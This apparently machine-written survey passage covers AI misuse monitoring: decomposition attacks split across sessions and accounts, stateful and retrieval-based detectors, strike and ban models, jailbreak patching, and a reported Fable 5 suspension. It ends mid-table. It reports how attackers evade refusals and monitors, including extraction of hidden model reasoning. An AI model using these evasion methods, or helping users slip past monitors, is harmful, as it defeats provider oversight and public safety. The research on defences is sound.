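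Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the timing of alarms on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using software tools. In each harmful transcript they marked a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action to when it carries out the final goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

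Some of the transcripts contain decomposition attacks, where each request looks harmless. The table shows how four monitors built on the same language model performed on them, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | Attacks first flagged within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
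| The combined purpose of all messages so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given all messages so far | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that it first extracts from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. It often raised an alarm at the user's message just before the agent did anything harmful. Across the monitors, nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. When alarms up to four messages before the harm window were counted as on time, the share of on-time alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

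For a provider defending against jailbreaks, an early alarm on a real attack is less of a failure than this scoring suggests. In a sample of 21 early alarms, 20 came after some harmful content had appeared. Early alarms are a bigger problem when the request is ambiguous or the model would have refused anyway. In a separate test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to cause harm. When judging the agent's actions, most of the monitor models still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations.

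The on-time figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers used the test data to choose the best threshold for each measure, and choosing it in advance lowered the share of on-time alarms by about 12 percentage points on average. One language model wrote all the agents' actions and tool results, and other models labelled where the harm began. The benchmark also includes attacks hidden in emails and other material that an agent reads. Monitors that judged the agent's actions could detect these attacks, while those that judged the purpose of the requests did little better than chance.

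### Harmful tasks split across conversations

A user can also split a task across separate sessions so that none contains all of it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which killed one person and injured seven. The attacker had used ChatGPT but had not asked it directly how to build a bomb. According to press reports quoted in the paper, he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A filter for openly harmful requests might catch little in such a case. The case does not establish how much the answers helped him, or whether a monitor with access to his whole history would have identified the danger.

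In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same subtasks in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The tasks concerned phishing and an incendiary weapon, and an attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Models refused less often the more the subtasks were separated. The effect varied considerably, and separation did not meaningfully raise the success rate on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

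When an attacker splits a harmful goal into separate questions, models usually answer them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, divided 600 harmful goals into five questions each and put them to eight models. The models answered without any refusal 89.65% of the time, partly refused 7.17% of the time and fully refused 3.18% of the time. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, but its combined answers were still among the more useful to an attacker. Recognising a risky question therefore does not prevent harm if the model still gives useful parts of the answer.

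Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect better models to be more useful in such attacks. Let R be the probability that a model's combined answers amount to something forbidden, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. For k questions, they prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

where Δ is the model's average excess loss, a measure of how far its predictions fall short of the ideal. With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.22. As models improve, Δ tends to shrink, so R has to move closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful plan, R* may be high. The theorem does not show that every larger model is more dangerous, since R* may also be low.

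Brown and colleagues define uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from the protected model, as the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with that model minus the share a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. Measuring it requires questions that are difficult for the weaker model and that the protected model refuses. Existing tests were poorly suited to this. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a leading test of dangerous knowledge.

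The researchers therefore generated 4,800 new questions. They kept a question only if strong models willing to answer it all gave the same answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% met all three conditions, including 50 on biology.

On those 50 questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%. Decomposition's advantage was smaller or absent on models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, 88.7% with the best jailbreak and 82% with decomposition. Each attack could make only 12 calls to the protected model per question, well within the limits that providers publish. The questions were multiple-choice, so the scores are a better guide to which attacks get past refusals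 than to how much harm someone could do with the answers.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues also designed a defence that follows a user across sessions. They call it a stateful buffer, and it works as follows:

1. A classifier gives each of the user's prompts a harmfulness score.
2. The system stores the highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history, up to a maximum of 30.
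3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts, in order from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the model judges the user harmful, the system flags the user and denies further requests.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because the judge can still see an old warning sign after a long period of ordinary use. Keeping only these prompts also limits how much text the judge has to read. In the tests, a user's history contained 10 to 400 prompts.

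To see what the buffer added, the researchers first tested detectors on single prompts. Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposed tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the prompts, including examples of the same attacks, raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, so decomposed tasks were still harder to detect.

With the fine-tuned Llama Guard as judge, the buffer raised the AUC on decomposed tasks from 0.76 to 0.79. The much larger Llama 3 70B was worse at judging single prompts, with an AUC of 0.71, but better at finding a pattern among many, with an AUC of 0.86 for users. Brown and colleagues also found that adaptive attackers could still significantly raise the false-positive rate of every classifier tested.

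The harmless prompts in these tests were also biology questions from WMDP, broken into parts. They are harder to distinguish from attacks than requests for recipes would be, so the AUC might be higher on a general service. But they are a realistic test of how the buffer would treat biologists, who are among the people most likely to be wrongly flagged. An AUC of 0.86 means a randomly chosen attacker would look less suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless user 14% of the time. When attackers are rare, most flags can be false even with a far better detector.

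The tests assume that the provider can trace every prompt to the same user, so they don't cover an attacker with several unlinked accounts.

### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's Magnet looks for the components of an attack that the model has already provided. They argue that a user can easily disguise the purpose of a request but has less control over whether the answer contains a usable component. A login page, for example, could belong to an ordinary website or a phishing kit, and it may become clear which only when other components appear.

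Experts first list the attacks that concern the provider and the components each one requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. It records the result as a row of ones and zeros. Magnet then combines the rows from all the user's sessions, so that a component counts as present if it has appeared in any of them:

V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

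Suppose an attack requires four components, and the monitor records a 1 for each component the user has obtained and a 0 for each one they haven't. If one session provides the first component, the user's record is 1000. If another session weeks later provides the third, the record becomes 1010, so the user has two of the four. The provider chooses what fraction of the components should trigger a flag. Obtaining the same component again doesn't change the record, and neither do harmless sessions.

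Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model in all three. The per-session detector assessed each conversation separately. The compression detector selected the 20 messages in the user's history that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, then used the model to give one verdict on them. It works much like the buffer that Brown and colleagues tested.

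| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (calculated from recall and F1) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Both methods that combined sessions found far more attacks than the one that judged each session separately, with little loss of precision. Magnet's lead over compression is much less certain, because a difference of three percentage points in recall represents only about five attacks in the balanced test set.

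All three detectors remained fairly stable when the researchers added harmless sessions. The researchers then added many copies of one suspicious session to each attack history. With 25 copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the duplicates took up space needed for other evidence. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%. The compression detector's recall did not fall steadily, though, and was 71% with 15 copies. The test supports the concern about limited storage, but not a precise estimate of how much recall is lost.

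Because Magnet's record is permanent, customers become more likely to match an attack list by accident the longer they use the service. A web developer, for example, may legitimately ask for login pages, email templates and hosting instructions over several years. The provider could delete old entries, but that would also help a patient attacker.

Magnet can detect only attacks whose components experts have listed in advance. Its tests cover two kinds of harm and an attacker who does not adapt or change accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses might link activity that user IDs do not link.

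### Finding related questions in a large history

An earlier version of this problem arose with image classifiers. An attacker who could see only a classifier's answers might submit many slightly altered copies of an image until one fooled it. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful detector that looked for queries unusually similar to one another. In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported that such stateful defences were not yet secure because attackers could adapt to them.

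Similarity is even less reliable when someone splits a harmful request into separate questions. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets. The person might ask about security features on tickets, printing images at home, resale markets and photographs for online listings. These questions have different subjects and few words in common, but they could serve the same purpose.

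Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find such connections. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training moves the embeddings of questions from the same task closer together. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the nearest earlier questions. A separate language model then judges the new question and the retrieved ones together, so the provider doesn't have to pass it the user's entire history.

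The researchers tested this on reworded questions that had not appeared in training. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system caught 52.1% of harmful tasks when it retrieved one related question and 74.1% when it retrieved five. Precision stayed above 91%. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, produced fewer false positives but caught only 58.5% of harmful tasks with five questions.

Better retrieval would not solve the whole problem. When the researchers gave the judges five questions known to belong to the same task as the new one, the best judge still caught only 77.5% of harmful tasks. Some tasks evidently look innocent even when a judge sees the related questions together.

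Liao and colleagues then added the test questions to a collection of 50,000 real queries from WildChat. Their system's top-ranked question belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. When they added questions that were similar in meaning but came from different tasks, the figure fell to 77.2%. For harmful tasks, with both the WildChat queries and the similar questions included, it was lower still, between 51.3% and 62.2% depending on the retrieval model. The main difficulty was distinguishing people who ask about related subjects for different reasons.

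That difficulty is likely to matter on a large service, where many people ask about the same sensitive subjects. If the system retrieves unrelated questions, it may combine them into a harmful plan that nobody had. Liao and colleagues therefore propose the method for monitoring and deciding which cases to examine first, and say it isn't a complete defence. The method would also require the provider to keep and search sensitive histories.

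### What providers disclose

Providers have published examples of misuse that extends beyond one conversation. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 threat report by Nimmo and colleagues on people who asked language models for help with separate steps of fraudulent job applications, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions. Each request was ordinary, so the provider had to consider many sequences of activity together to find the scheme. According to Isak and Dressman, recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the security company Gambit Security also describe attackers who used several accounts, sessions or models to refine harmful material.

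Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tamkin and colleagues as an example of analysis that covers groups of users, and they describe their own tests as the first of stateful defences for individual users of language models. Liao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer memory features that carry information from one chat to another for the user's convenience. A safety monitor could store and search information in similar ways, but offering a memory feature doesn't show that a provider uses it to detect misuse.

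The threat reports describe attacks that someone noticed, so they cannot show what share of decomposed attacks providers miss. The detection rates for Magnet, the buffer and the retrieval system come from constructed tests. Liao and colleagues say researchers would need private production logs, which they cannot access, to estimate how common such attacks are in practice.

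## Warnings, suspensions, bans and patches

When a detector flags a conversation, the provider can block the reply, but the user may try again. To prevent that, the provider has to act on the account, for example by banning the user. It can also study the flagged conversation and patch the weakness behind it, which can stop other users who rely on the same jailbreak.

### From a flag to a ban

Most flags come from software, because no company could employ enough people to read every conversation. Others come from user reports. SlashGear's *Can You Get Banned From Using ChatGPT?* quotes an OpenAI policy from early 2025 that says the company finds violations through automated systems, human review and user reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of proactive detection and user reports.

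OpenAI escalates a limited number of these cases for deeper investigation when it sees signs of serious real-world harm. Its staff then assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when a threat to others appears credible and imminent.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. The policy forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorisation. If Anthropic suspects a violation of any rule, it may warn the user, throttle or limit their access, suspend them, or terminate their access. The policy sets no order for these steps and no number of warnings, so Anthropic can ban someone after a single violation.

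The new wording gives Anthropic more room to act on incomplete evidence, because it requires only suspicion of a violation. An earlier version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces, allowed Anthropic to act if it "learn[ed]" of one. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, also lists the mention of warnings as new. But Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) already listed warnings as an enforcement action, so that part of the change probably records an existing practice.

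Under the policy, an answer blocked by Anthropic's real-time filters does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules. Someone at Anthropic, or another automated system, has to find further grounds before the company treats the user as an offender.

OpenAI describes three main steps: a warning, a temporary safety suspension and a permanent closure. It lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for a warning, and continued violations can lead to further restrictions or closure. For some violations, the user first gets a chance to correct the problem. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. Users can appeal at each step, usually through a link in the email about the decision.

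Business Today describes OpenAI's November 2026 rules on requests for child sexual abuse material. When ChatGPT detects such a request, it ends the conversation and displays a warning, and a signed-in user can no longer find or reopen the chat. OpenAI may also suspend the account and email the user the reason and the length of the suspension. It has not published a standard length. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure of the account. Users do not regain access while an appeal is pending.

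These rules don't currently apply to business, education or healthcare workspaces, or to voice mode, the desktop apps or the coding tool Codex. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning, but they have no account for OpenAI to suspend.

Enforcement is harder when the customer is a company with users of its own. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. As with rate limits, one attacker among a chatbot's many users may add little to the total. If the total crosses a threshold, the warning goes to the company that runs the chatbot, which then has to find the person responsible. OpenAI suggests that API customers use its moderation tool to identify content that may break the rules.

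### How many accounts providers ban

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the following six months, and the January 2026 update gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

These totals include people who opened accounts from unsupported countries or otherwise broke the terms of service. They contain no separate figure for jailbreaking, so the increase may have little to do with it. A large operation that creates accounts automatically could also add thousands of bans while involving few people.

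The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day. At five minutes each, Anthropic would need more than 650 people working eight-hour days to review them all. The company may well review similar accounts in groups, but with this many bans, software probably makes many of the decisions with little or no human review of the individual case.

Appeals are few enough for people to handle. Anthropic received 398,000 in the first half of 2026, about 2,200 a day, and overturned 42,000 bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of account bans, close to the 3.3% of late 2024. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to 11%. That rise could reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviews or a different mix of violations.

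### A model of strikes

A strike rule bans an account after a set number of flags. To estimate how much protection this gives with a simple model, suppose an attacker keeps trying to get one harmful answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, and a success raises no flag. A failed attempt raises a flag with probability f = 0.5.

An attempt then has a 10% chance of success, a 45% chance of failing with a flag and a 45% chance of failing without one. A failure without a flag leaves the attacker where they were, so it affects only how long the process takes. Among the attempts that end in either a success or a flag, the share of successes is

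q = p / (p + (1 − p)f) = 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

This is q, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the first flag. The probability of reaching the k-th flag without succeeding is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of succeeding before the k-th flag is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table also shows the result for a model that is ten times harder to jailbreak, with p = 0.01.

| Account banned at | Chance of success if 1 attempt in 10 works | Chance of success if 1 attempt in 100 works |
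|---|---|---|
| First flag | 18% | 2% |
| Third flag | 45% | 6% |
| Fifth flag | 63% | 10% |
| Tenth flag | 87% | 18% |

With the weaker model, even a one-strike rule, the strictest, gives attackers an 18% chance of success. Flagging every failed attempt would lower that only to 10%, because the first attempt might work. Making the model harder to break has a much larger effect. With the harder model, a provider could wait for the tenth flag before acting and attackers would still have only an 18% chance.

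A provider has good reason to be that lenient. Suppose a harmless customer sends 200 messages a day. At the flag rate of Anthropic's production classifier, a one-strike rule would close the account after ten days on average, and a three-strike rule after about a month.

Strikes therefore have to expire, or a reviewer has to remove the mistaken ones. If strikes expire at the end of each day and the customer's flags come independently, the customer would collect three strikes on roughly one day in 6,500. An attacker who spends 15 minutes on each attempt would typically collect three in under two hours. However, daily expiry helps a patient attacker, who can make a few attempts a day for weeks. It also protects people such as virologists less, because their flags are likely to cluster.

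How long a review takes can matter more than the number of strikes. If a provider bans at the first flag but needs time to review it, the attacker can keep trying until the provider decides. With the weaker model, ten more attempts would raise the chance of success from 18% to 71%, and at 15 minutes each they would take two and a half hours. This delayed ban is worse for the provider than an instant ban at the fifth flag. An automatic temporary suspension can prevent these extra attempts while a person decides whether to ban the account.

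Enforcement looks stronger when an attacker needs several answers. If the attacker needs three and has to jailbreak the model separately for each one, the chance of getting them all before the third flag is 4.5%, compared with 45% for a single answer. A universal jailbreak removes much of this advantage.

Like the earlier formula for repeated tries, this model understates the chances of attackers who learn from their failures. But a provider may later discover a success that went unflagged and ban the user before they get more answers.

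### Silent flags and visible warnings

In the model, attackers never learn that they have been flagged. If they did, they might give up, or they might learn what to avoid. Suppose the first flag brings a visible warning, and attackers who carry on become harder to detect, so that f falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Their chance of success before the third flag rises from 45% to 61%. Attackers who quit at the warning can succeed only before it, and their chance of doing so is 18%. In this example, a visible warning stops more attackers than a silent flag if at least a little over a third of them quit.

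Warnings probably deter some attackers more than others. A curious teenager may stop at the first email from the provider, while a criminal group may treat it as useful information. If users could see a count of their strikes, careful attackers would also know when to stop using an account. A provider can limit these problems by giving users the general reason for a warning without revealing which message triggered the flag or how many strikes remain.

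When a provider flags an account without telling the user, attackers keep revealing their methods. The provider can use the extra conversations to find linked accounts and prepare a patch, but the attacker may obtain a harmful answer in the meantime. Innocent users who do not know they have been flagged cannot explain themselves or change how they ask, and they may learn of the problem only when they lose their account.

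Some ChatGPT users say this has happened to them. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, collects complaints from November 2026 about sudden bans. One subscriber to the $200-a-month plan said their account was deactivated without notice. Another user said OpenAI rejected two appeals within minutes. Nobody has verified the complaints, and OpenAI has not said how many people lost their accounts or how many bans were mistakes.

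### What enforcement has achieved

Providers have disclosed a few examples of how quickly they act. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the hidden working that a model produces before its answer. The people behind it apparently wanted to train another model on this material. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the campaign began at low volume on 1 July and surged on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. OpenAI then found a related group of more than 15,000 users and had completely stopped their activity by 28 July.

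The campaign therefore lasted about four weeks, but OpenAI ended it within four days of the start of the surge. It is unclear when OpenAI first noticed the smaller stream of requests. The accounts averaged at most four requests each during the surge, so a per-account limit would hardly have affected them. OpenAI had to link the accounts to one another before it could see the scale of the operation.

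OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its checks on new ones and closed a route that the attackers had used to recover the model's hidden reasoning. They wanted to copy the model's abilities rather than cause physical harm, but they did manipulate it into revealing reasoning that its developer had configured it to withhold. The case shows that a provider can quickly find and stop a large group once its activity becomes conspicuous. It is weaker evidence that a provider can do the same with a single attacker who needs only a few answers.

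Anthropic's action against life-science researchers in 2026 involved a more dangerous subject and left more doubt about the users. The company blocked several users whose work looked suspiciously close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on a *New York Times* report. These users had used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it and had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic also found requests made through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

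One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus and study, among other things, how it spreads. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because of the combination of sensitive work and concealment. Its rules against access from unsupported regions would have justified a ban even if the research was innocent.

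Tom's Guide does not report how long the accounts were active before Anthropic blocked them, or how much useful help their users had received. The blocks may have interrupted a weapons project or inconvenienced researchers who hid their location only because they could not otherwise use Claude. This uncertainty is likely to recur in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask many of the same questions.

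OpenAI's reports on malicious use cover a wider range of activity. The company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*. Some of the banned accounts had suspected links to Chinese government bodies, and their users had asked for help with plans to monitor social media. Others belonged to suspected Russian-speaking criminal groups that were trying to develop malware.

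OpenAI reported that its models had refused openly malicious requests, and that it had found no evidence that the models gave the attackers new offensive capabilities. If the attackers gained none, the bans removed people who were misusing the service but may have prevented little additional harm. OpenAI also noticed that persistent users were changing their behaviour to hide signs that AI had written their material. An unknown number of other networks may have adapted well enough to escape notice, and a count of disrupted networks would leave them out.

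### How providers patch a jailbreak

To patch a jailbreak, the provider collects conversations in which it worked and produces variations on them, so that a classifier learns the general pattern as well as the original wording. The provider adds harmless requests that look similar and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Before release, it tests the new version on fresh attacks, because a patch that blocks only the original examples is easy to get around, and on ordinary traffic, because one that generalises too widely will refuse legitimate work.

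The provider can get examples from its own monitoring, from hired red teamers or from outsiders who report what they find. Monitoring works only if the provider keeps conversations long enough to study them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it needed the data to research and mitigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged that the requirement caused real difficulties with customers.

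Anthropic's usage policy prohibits jailbreaking without its permission, so independent researchers can lose access for doing the testing that patches depend on. A bounty programme addresses this problem by authorising people to attack the system and paying them for what they report. Anthropic used one to test its classifiers, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the programme had missed, so Anthropic still needs reports from other sources.

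Patching quickly matters most when people share a jailbreak. Suppose people use it ten times on the first day and the number of uses doubles every day. If the provider patches it after seven days, people will have used it 1,270 times. If the provider patches it after three days, they will have used it only 70 times, which is 94% fewer. If use had stayed at ten times a day, the earlier patch would have prevented only 57% of uses.

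Patches and bans can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Someone who copies a working jailbreak may never fail and so may never earn a strike, but when many people use the same technique, the provider has more chances to notice it and patch it. The patch then protects against users the provider has not identified. If one attacker keeps a technique private, the provider may have too few examples to patch it, but that attacker's many failed attempts may be enough for a ban.

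### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak, which Anthropic had not yet patched, by ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a version of it with extra safeguards that make it suitable for public use. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. To comply with the order, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models remained available.

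The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government held that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave the user Mythos-level capabilities. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern.

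Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to little more than asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular piece of software. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers from Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

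Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry, including its own, was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find universal ones in future. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to monitor use so that it could detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It argued that no leading company could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

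The disagreement was about uplift. If other models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 would have denied attackers very little. But a demonstration on easy flaws doesn't show what the same technique could do on harder ones, and the government may have been more worried about the difficult ones. The public evidence doesn't settle the point, and Techzine observed at the time that outsiders knew very little about the jailbreak. The government and Anthropic had also been in conflict for months over the use of the company's technology in surveillance and autonomous weapons, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the decision as a purely technical one.

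The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The *Financial Times* reported that his letter to the company referred to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

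By then Anthropic had trained an improved classifier to patch the weakness. By its own account in The Free Press Journal, the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The finding about the old safeguards fits Anthropic's claim that the original weakness was limited, but it comes from Anthropic's summary of the tests.

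A 99% block rate protects well against casual users but less well against persistent ones. If 1% of attempts still succeed, 50 independent attempts give a 39.5% chance of at least one success. If the third blocked attempt closed the account, that chance would fall to about 3%. Anthropic could hardly apply such a rule here, because the technique it described resembles an ordinary request from a programmer. It instead sends blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers whom the classifier blocks by mistake still get an answer.

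The suspension was the first known time the United States used export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to the law firm analysis on Mondaq. It affected every Fable 5 user, whereas a ban would have affected only the accounts that misused the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners with government approval. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

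## New accounts, pooled accounts and identity checks

Bans and most rate limits and flags apply to an account, but the person or group using it may be able to open another. If the provider can't connect the new account to the old one, the attacker starts again with no strikes. In the strike model, an attacker whose attempts succeed one time in ten has a 45% chance of getting an answer before the third flag. With three accounts, the chance is 1 − 0.548³, or about 84%.

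| Accounts used, each banned at the third flag | Chance of success if 1 attempt in 10 works | Chance of success if 1 attempt in 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 6% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 45% |

An attacker who keeps opening accounts until one succeeds would need an average of 2.2 against the weaker model and 17 against the harder one. If each account costs $5, the credit that opens OpenAI's lowest paid API tier, the attacker would spend about $11 or $86, which wouldn't deter someone who seriously wanted the answer.

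Opening a new account can also take time and expose the attacker to identification. Both burdens are small for an ordinary chat account. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like*, the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, and asks for one only when a customer creates a first API key. An identity check is a bigger obstacle, because attackers have to reveal who they are or use someone else's identity. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include such checks among the safeguards of a hypothetical developer. They expect a banned novice to have difficulty opening new accounts and to arouse suspicion by trying, and they propose separately testing how long it takes to get back in.

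### How providers link accounts

Providers can look for links between accounts by comparing payment details, phone numbers, devices, network addresses and identity documents. They can also check for matching patterns of behaviour, such as similar requests sent at similar times. Each kind of evidence can link unrelated accounts or miss real links.

| Evidence | Why one person may look like several | Why several people may look like one |
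|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The person has more than one card | A family or company shares a card |
| Phone number | The person has work and private numbers | A phone company reassigns an old number |
| Device | The person uses a phone and a laptop | A household or library shares a computer |
| Network address | The person moves between home and mobile networks | Everyone in an office shares an address |
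| Identity document | The person has a passport and a driving licence | Two people have the same name and date of birth |

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor combining requests may miss an attack if it splits one attacker's history, and may block innocent people if it merges those of unrelated users.

False matches are hard to avoid on a large service. Suppose a provider compares each new account with the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. Even if only one in 100 million comparisons wrongly matched unrelated accounts, an innocent new customer would have about an 11% chance of matching at least one banned account. A provider therefore needs several kinds of evidence before it bans someone for an old offence. A weaker match might justify a lower rate limit or a request for identification.

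### When the provider cannot link the accounts

Sun and colleagues studied decomposition attacks in which the provider cannot reliably connect the accounts sending the requests. They distinguish between the requests that a provider can connect (a "linkable group") and the requests whose answers reach the same person or team (an "access coalition").

Suppose a provider receives requests from three accounts, each for one component of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three unrelated programmers, or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. The provider's records can be identical in both cases, and any monitor that relies on those records must then treat the two cases alike. A better language model might recognise the components more reliably, but it could not determine where the answers go. Sun and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to anything else the provider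 calculates from the requests, including the answers its model would give.

The monitor can still stop attacks by blocking innocent people who ask for the same components. To stop a task, it only has to block one component, so it should choose the one that innocent users request least often. Let D be the number of innocent requests it would have to block to stop every task in this way, and B the average number it actually blocks. If attackers get one attempt at each component and their requests can't be distinguished from innocent ones, the lowest success rate the monitor can guarantee for every task is

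max(0, 1 − B/D)

The researchers built 91 computer-security tasks that models refused when asked directly, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same components. D is 1,998 here, or 17.5% of the innocent requests. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of all the innocent requests, about 114, the formula gives a success rate of 94%.

The provider does much better if innocent users have established accounts and attackers have new ones. The monitor can then block certain components only for new accounts, which stopped every attack limited to one attempt and blocked about 0.8% of innocent requests. But when attackers could try again after a block, their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. A program that learned only from whether each request got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that did not adapt.

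Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical monitors. Each could block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same components and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, 97.6% of attacks succeeded against the best monitor that met both limits. One of the eight, adapted from a recent design by Brown and colleagues that groups similar conversations across accounts, blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it. The monitors did better on unfamiliar tasks when few innocent users wanted the same components. Under those conditions, one monitor held attackers' success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% when they were allowed five attempts.

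The researchers gave another monitor an exact record of which component each request would supply, to test whether the others had failed because they misunderstood the requests.

| What the monitor knows | Attacks that succeed | Innocent requests for the same components that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
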